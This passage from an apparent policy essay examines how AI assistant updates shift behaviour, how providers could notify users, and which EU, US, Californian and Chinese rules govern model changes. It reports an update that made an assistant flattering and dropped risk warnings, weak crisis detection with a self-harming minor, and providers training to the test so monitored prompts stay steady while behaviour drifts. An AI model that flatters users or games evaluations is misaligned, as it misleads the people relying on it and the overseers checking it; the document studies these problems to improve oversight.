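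*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly when the model changed. Participants searched for matches to historical photographs over eight rounds, and the software picked one of two face-recognition models at random for each round without telling them. The researchers report that people had difficulty noticing the changes and came up with conflicting theories about how the system worked. Chatbot users may notice changes more easily, because a chatbot gives them more information than a list of faces does, but they have no fixed set of rounds to compare.

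People can also notice a real change but misdescribe it. Many #keep4o posts complained that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an automated judge score the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores were nearly the same for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83), but scores for crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20 and those for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

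They conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They may be partly right, but the experiment is a weak test of the complaint. Every model received a system prompt telling it to "be warm", which would tend to hide any difference in how warm the models are by default. The experiment also used GPT-5-mini through the API, not the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to the complaints by working on the personality of its later models, which suggests that it thought they had some merit.

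### What a notice could contain

Suppose a provider makes its assistant's replies shorter, and the person planning the bakery opens the app the next morning. A useful notice might read:

> On 3 March we changed the model that answers chats on the Free and Plus plans. Replies are shorter and contain fewer warnings. In our tests, 80% of replies about business plans mentioned the main risk, down from 90%. We trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, including yours. You can opt out in Settings. You can switch back to the previous version until 3 June.

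It takes about twenty seconds to read. The date and the plans let users work out whether the update could explain something odd. These details would have spared Claude Code users some confusion in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's changes reached different customers on different days. The fall from 90% to 80% is the most valuable part, because the bakery owner learns from it to ask about risks explicitly. Providers leave this part out more often than any other.

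The line about ratings is difficult to write. A provider that keeps good records can tell users whether their ratings went into the training data, but not what effect those ratings had, because they were mixed with many other people's. The provider can be more exact about memory. If the assistant's advice has become softer because of a stored note about the user's lifelong dream, the app can show the note and offer to delete it.

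Providers have offered several partial ways to keep the old behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations on those plans can turn on certain older models for a limited transition period. OpenAI's tone settings let anyone ask a new model to sound friendlier, but it is still a different model. Wu points out that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, so developers lost access to that version when OpenAI removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API four days after the retirement. For companion apps, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of a research paper on OpenAI's forum, lists gradual "sunset modes" and readable exports of old chats.

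Rahimzadeh and colleagues also recommend keeping established models available during transitions where possible. Lai's sample offers suggestive evidence that choice matters. In it, 52% of posts containing words such as "forced" also mentioned rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts containing little or nothing about losing a choice. But only 31 posts contained such words, and people who write about being forced are likely to write about rights anyway.

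A provider shouldn't always let users return to an earlier version. In one conversation Keeman and Keeman studied, which involved a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. If a provider withdraws a version because it is dangerous, it still owes users an explanation and perhaps a copy of their chats, but not access to that version.

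### Objections to notices

Providers change their products constantly, and people ignore messages that arrive too often. If Cursor sent a notice for every checkpoint, users would get almost five a day at its fastest pace. A provider could instead log every change publicly and notify users only when a behaviour they rely on has shifted by more than a set amount. It should measure that shift from the last version it told users about, so that small changes can't add up to a large one without notice.

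There is little evidence on how quickly people would tire of these messages. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of on-screen warnings about chatbot risks. The warnings had a clearer effect on how closely participants examined individual answers than on how much they trusted chatbots overall. People therefore seem to absorb some of the information in such messages, but the trial was too short to show whether they would still read them after a year.

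A notice might also make people imagine changes. A user who is told that replies are now "more measured" may find an answer cold that would have seemed ordinary the day before. This probably does happen, especially when notices are vague. A specific notice is easier to check. If it says that the number of warnings has changed, for example, users can count the warnings in a few replies. Giving no notice doesn't prevent imagined changes either, as the complaints about Claude in April 2024 suggest. Anthropic said then that it had changed nothing.

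The most serious worry is that disclosing details could help people misuse the assistant. For example, people could exploit a list of the dangerous requests that a new model refuses less often, or use an exact account of how ratings become rewards to plant false information through feedback. A provider can deal with both risks by naming only the general area until it has fixed the fault. Most of what users want to know doesn't carry this risk.

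### Testing whether notices work

No published experiment seems to have compared chat assistant users who were notified of a real update with users who were not. The closest study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), used a simple computer game. Each of 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls while avoiding lava, and corrected its mistakes. The software then replaced the agent with whichever alternative best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

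One group received only a text notice that the agent had been updated. The others watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. They saw either the board they had given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had given feedback on chose correctly 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although they felt better informed about what their feedback had done.

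The text-only group ended with the weakest agents, scoring 8.11 on average against 9.77 for the group that saw the most contrasting board. The text-only group also had no way to reject an update, so its lower score could come from poorer information, the lack of choice, or both.

For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to show users an old and a new reply to a question on which the two versions differ sharply. The bakery question would be a good one if the new version had dropped its warning. But software could find the game's most revealing board automatically because the game had an agreed score, which conversations lack. A provider that picks its own examples may also prefer ones in which the new version looks good.

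A provider could test this with little extra effort during an ordinary rollout by giving everyone the same update, showing a notice to a random half, and asking both groups a week later what had changed. It should also check whether people who saw the notice took more care in the areas where the assistant had become worse. Asking only whether they liked the notice would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o, since users would probably prefer the most reassuring notice.

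## Legal duties to control and announce changes

Providers make most decisions about notices themselves, but several laws already cover products and services that change after people start using them. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with other products or dangers in mind.

We can compare these duties by applying them to an update like OpenAI's of April 2025. In this example, a provider trains a general assistant partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the assistant becomes more agreeable. It no longer warns the person planning the bakery, a paying subscriber in Lyon, that the first year is risky.

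### Consumer contracts in the EU

This user's best claim comes from consumer law. Article 19 of the European Union's Digital Content Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) covers companies that supply a digital service over a period of time. A company may alter the service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. It must explain the change clearly and can't charge the consumer extra for it. EU countries have applied the directive through their own laws since January 2022. The directive covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, so a free chatbot account may qualify.

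If the change harms the consumer's access to the service, or use of it, in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its timing and the consumer's right to end the contract. The consumer can do so free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change itself, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets consumers keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. OpenAI did something similar for paying customers in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o after removing it.

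Making an assistant more agreeable isn't a repair, so the provider in the example would have to tell the user about it. In its note of April 2025, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". This wording probably doesn't explain an increase in flattery clearly, but a court would have to decide.

Whether the provider owes advance notice is harder to decide. Advice that leaves out the main risk is worse advice, but the provider has to judge the harm before release, when its A/B test may show that people like the new version. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the directive, the harm should be judged objectively, based partly on what is normal for services of the same type. A user who enjoyed the flattery at the time could therefore still argue that the change was harmful, though the provider could respond that its competitors flatter their users just as much.

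Luka's removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023 looks like a much clearer case for its European subscribers, because a feature they had paid for disappeared without warning. But the right to leave adds little for someone on a monthly plan, who can cancel anyway. The directive also protects only consumers. If an update breaks a travel agency's booking assistant, the agency has to rely on its contract with the provider.

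### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly addresses AI systems that change, but its detailed rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices. Answering an ordinary question, such as one about a bakery, does not make an assistant high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those for accuracy, training data and human oversight.

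*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) examines "substantial modification", the Act's central term for later changes. It means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system legally counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a new source of training data can require one if it affects compliance. A provider that began training a high-risk system on thumbs ratings would therefore have to consider whether the system needed a new assessment.

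The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system "and its performance" don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore retrain a high-risk system every few hours, as often as Cursor retrains Composer, without a new assessment each time.

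Whether the exception covers a change depends largely on how precise the plan has to be. If the plan says "we will retrain the system every month on user ratings" and the system has become more agreeable after six months, the provider planned the retraining but not the result. Since the exception mentions performance as well as the system, the better reading is that the plan must also set limits on the results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) similarly concludes that the accuracy figure providers must declare in the instructions for use should describe the training recipe, because a test of one checkpoint doesn't describe the next version. But the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy or explicitly require providers to estimate how often retrained versions will fail.

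The Act also does not set a numerical threshold for substantial change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a medical example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Engineers can supply that figure as evidence, but it is a legal decision whether the update is a substantial modification. Almost anyone would worry about this 18-point fall, but people could argue at length over a fall of two points.

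Unplanned drift is harder still. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that if the provider did not foresee and test continuous learning, any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification. But a provider can't tell a real change from random variation unless it can replay what the agent did, including its tools and memory. A null test would therefore be useful legal evidence as well as good engineering.

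### Feedback loops and monitoring

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations (European Commission, *Article 15*). OpenAI created such a loop, though not in a high-risk system, when it reused responses containing "goblin" as training examples. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arguably creates one too.

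Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Data on user satisfaction would not be enough, because those requirements concern matters such as accuracy. The article does not oblige providers to announce each change to the people using the system.

The Act requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that include the system's declared accuracy and any changes the provider has determined in advance. A hospital that buys a high-risk system should therefore know what changes the provider plans to make, but its patients may not.

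### Delays and remaining gaps

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group, along with other products that already have their own EU safety laws.

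The law firm Steptoe points out that the Omnibus did not defer the duties on general-purpose models and that the Act's transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. A provider must make clear to the user in Lyon that the assistant is an AI, but this duty doesn't require the provider to say that the assistant has changed.

The Omnibus also makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most assistants that companies build on their own general-purpose models. This will make it easier to know which authority to complain to. The office can demand information and impose fines, but it can only fine a provider that has broken a rule.

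If a start-up turns the general assistant into a high-risk medical adviser, the start-up becomes the provider of that system. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must cooperate and, where relevant, inform the start-up of known limitations and failure modes. If the original provider knew that training on ratings had made the assistant too agreeable, this would seem to be such a limitation. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system, which it can presumably do in its terms of use.

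### The FDA's plan for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in much more detail how to approve changes in advance. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without asking again.

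FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker must set the pass marks before testing.
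3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do together.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

Several details would have helped in the cases described earlier. The maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, which would reveal gradual drift. The impact assessment covers the kind of interaction between changes that OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o. If an update misses its pass mark and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and not release the update.

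The guidance would also make it difficult to train a medical assistant on user approval. A maker has to justify its reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. Thumbs ratings are a poor choice, because someone with chest pain may welcome being told that it is probably indigestion, even when it is not. Planned changes should also aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and greater popularity does not count as either. A maker could perhaps still use ratings to improve the wording of advice, if it tested every version against sound medical judgements.

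The FDA recommends that the maker tell users in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may affect its performance, its inputs or how people use it. As updates come out, the maker should add a description of them and a summary of current performance where appropriate. The plan should also explain how the maker will tell users about differences in performance and known problems that an update fixed. This is close to the list of improvements and losses that Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed for release notes.

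It is less clear that such a plan could work for an assistant that will discuss anything. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, whereas one round of training can alter the tone, length and vocabulary of an assistant's answers. The agency suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go and advises makers to discuss such updates with it early.

If the user in Lyon asks the same general assistant about a rash instead of a bakery, these medical rules don't automatically apply. Whether they apply depends mainly on what the company intends the product to do, not on what people ask it. Two people could therefore get the same bad medical advice from the same weights, one through a regulated medical product and the other through a general chatbot.

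### Reports on the most powerful models

Two other sets of rules cover general assistants directly, but they focus on extreme risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on models. Abraham and Bucknall note that it covers documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that a change, such as further training, has seriously weakened their case that the model's risks are acceptable.

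These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale harmful manipulation. An assistant that became extremely good at exploiting people's wish for approval might count as a manipulation risk, but one that became moderately more agreeable probably would not. Even if it did, the company would have to update a report to the AI Office, and the user in Lyon might never see it.

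California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers have considerable room to decide that a round of training on ratings doesn't qualify.

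If the provider does publish a report, it would have to include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The provider could include all of this without disclosing the flattery, even if the assistant gave medical advice.

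### Functions that disappear

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. One of these rules, which would fit companion apps better, would require providers that take functions offline to take steps such as giving advance notice or making a public statement.

Such a rule would have covered a change like Luka's removal of roleplay. It would do little about an assistant that gradually becomes more agreeable, or a medical adviser that still answers every question but recommends a doctor less often, because neither has lost a function.

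### One update under five sets of rules

The table shows what the provider would have to do after the update in the example, assuming each set of rules covers the provider and the user.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | General assistant | Product sold for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Content Directive | In application | Tell consumers, and do so in advance if the harm is more than minor | The same, but serious harm is easier to show |
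| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Start in December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices | No duty | If high-risk, get a new assessment for a substantial change, unless the provider fixed it in advance |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tell the AI Office if the change undermines the case on severe risks | The same |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a report if this is a "substantially modified" frontier model | The same |
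| FDA change control plan | Available under federal law, with guidance reissued in August 2025 | No duty | Follow the authorised plan, including its terms for informing users, or return to the FDA if the change is significant |

Only the consumer directive clearly requires the provider to tell the user in Lyon about the change. It is the least technical of the five and doesn't mention models, training or tests.

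### A proposal for three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with triggers tied to what a system does or which parts of it have changed. They had found in their scorecard that providers document launches better than changes in behaviour. They note that the Commission's guidelines contain one numerical threshold for modifications, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. Computing power is a poor guide to behaviour, since Kaplan changed small models considerably with only 6,000 training examples.

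The table sets out the three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation and possibly reconsider the system's legal classification |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move further than a calibrated threshold | Update the model's documentation |
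| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because nobody has to measure behaviour. In spring 2026, it would have required Anthropic to disclose the 25-word limit in Claude Code's system prompt and the lower effort setting, which Anthropic had announced anyway. The list doesn't mention how a harness manages a conversation, so a provider could dispute whether the trigger also covered the clearing of old reasoning.

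The more agreeable assistant would not set off the component trigger, because training on ratings changes the weights but none of the listed parts. A model can also flatter people more without scoring differently on benchmarks or refusing fewer dangerous requests, so the assistant would probably not set off the capability trigger either, leaving only the drift trigger.

Software can measure drift by converting old and new replies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and comparing them. Flattering replies would probably produce a measurable shift, but so might a new habit of using bullet points, so someone would still have to read the replies to find out whether the change mattered. The provider would then update the model's documentation under the EU Code. This could help regulators and companies that build on the model, but the user in Lyon would learn about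 the change only if the provider also published it.

The same three triggers would apply if the general assistant gave medical advice. A fixed safety test could include medical emergencies, and a full re-evaluation might follow if the assistant started recommending urgent care much less often. This would help people who ask a general chatbot about chest pain, because rules based on intended use may not cover them.

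### Thresholds, training to the test and cost

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. Setting actual thresholds would be difficult. A regulator might require updated documentation whenever the rate of harmful replies rises by five percentage points. But if a model gives harmful replies only to a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the overall rate can rise by only about two points, which would not trigger the requirement.

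A one-point threshold would catch more changes but, with a test suite as small as Kaplan's, would often raise false alarms. The regulator could require far more prompts. It could also require separate thresholds for vulnerable users, but providers would first need to identify those users.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could also train to the test. If a company knows which prompts the regulator uses, it can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the rest of the assistant drifts. This can happen unintentionally, as it did when Williams and colleagues added safety examples to their training data. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, would make this harder but not impossible.

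The burden of testing depends heavily on how often a provider updates its model. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If it tested each one with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have to handle about 88 false alarms a year even if the model's behaviour never changed. Running the full test only once a week would reduce that burden, but users could then be exposed to a harmful checkpoint for several days before anyone noticed.

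Abraham and Bucknall expect that providers will resist the added costs and audits, and that regulators will have to negotiate the thresholds. They point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under formal rules on changes. Regulators could also avoid setting one threshold for every assistant by following the FDA, which reviews the limits each maker proposes for its own product. But the agency then has to examine every plan, and a general assistant would need limits for a very large number of uses. Open-weight models pose a different problem, because the original developer may never know that someone has retrained one and deployed it.
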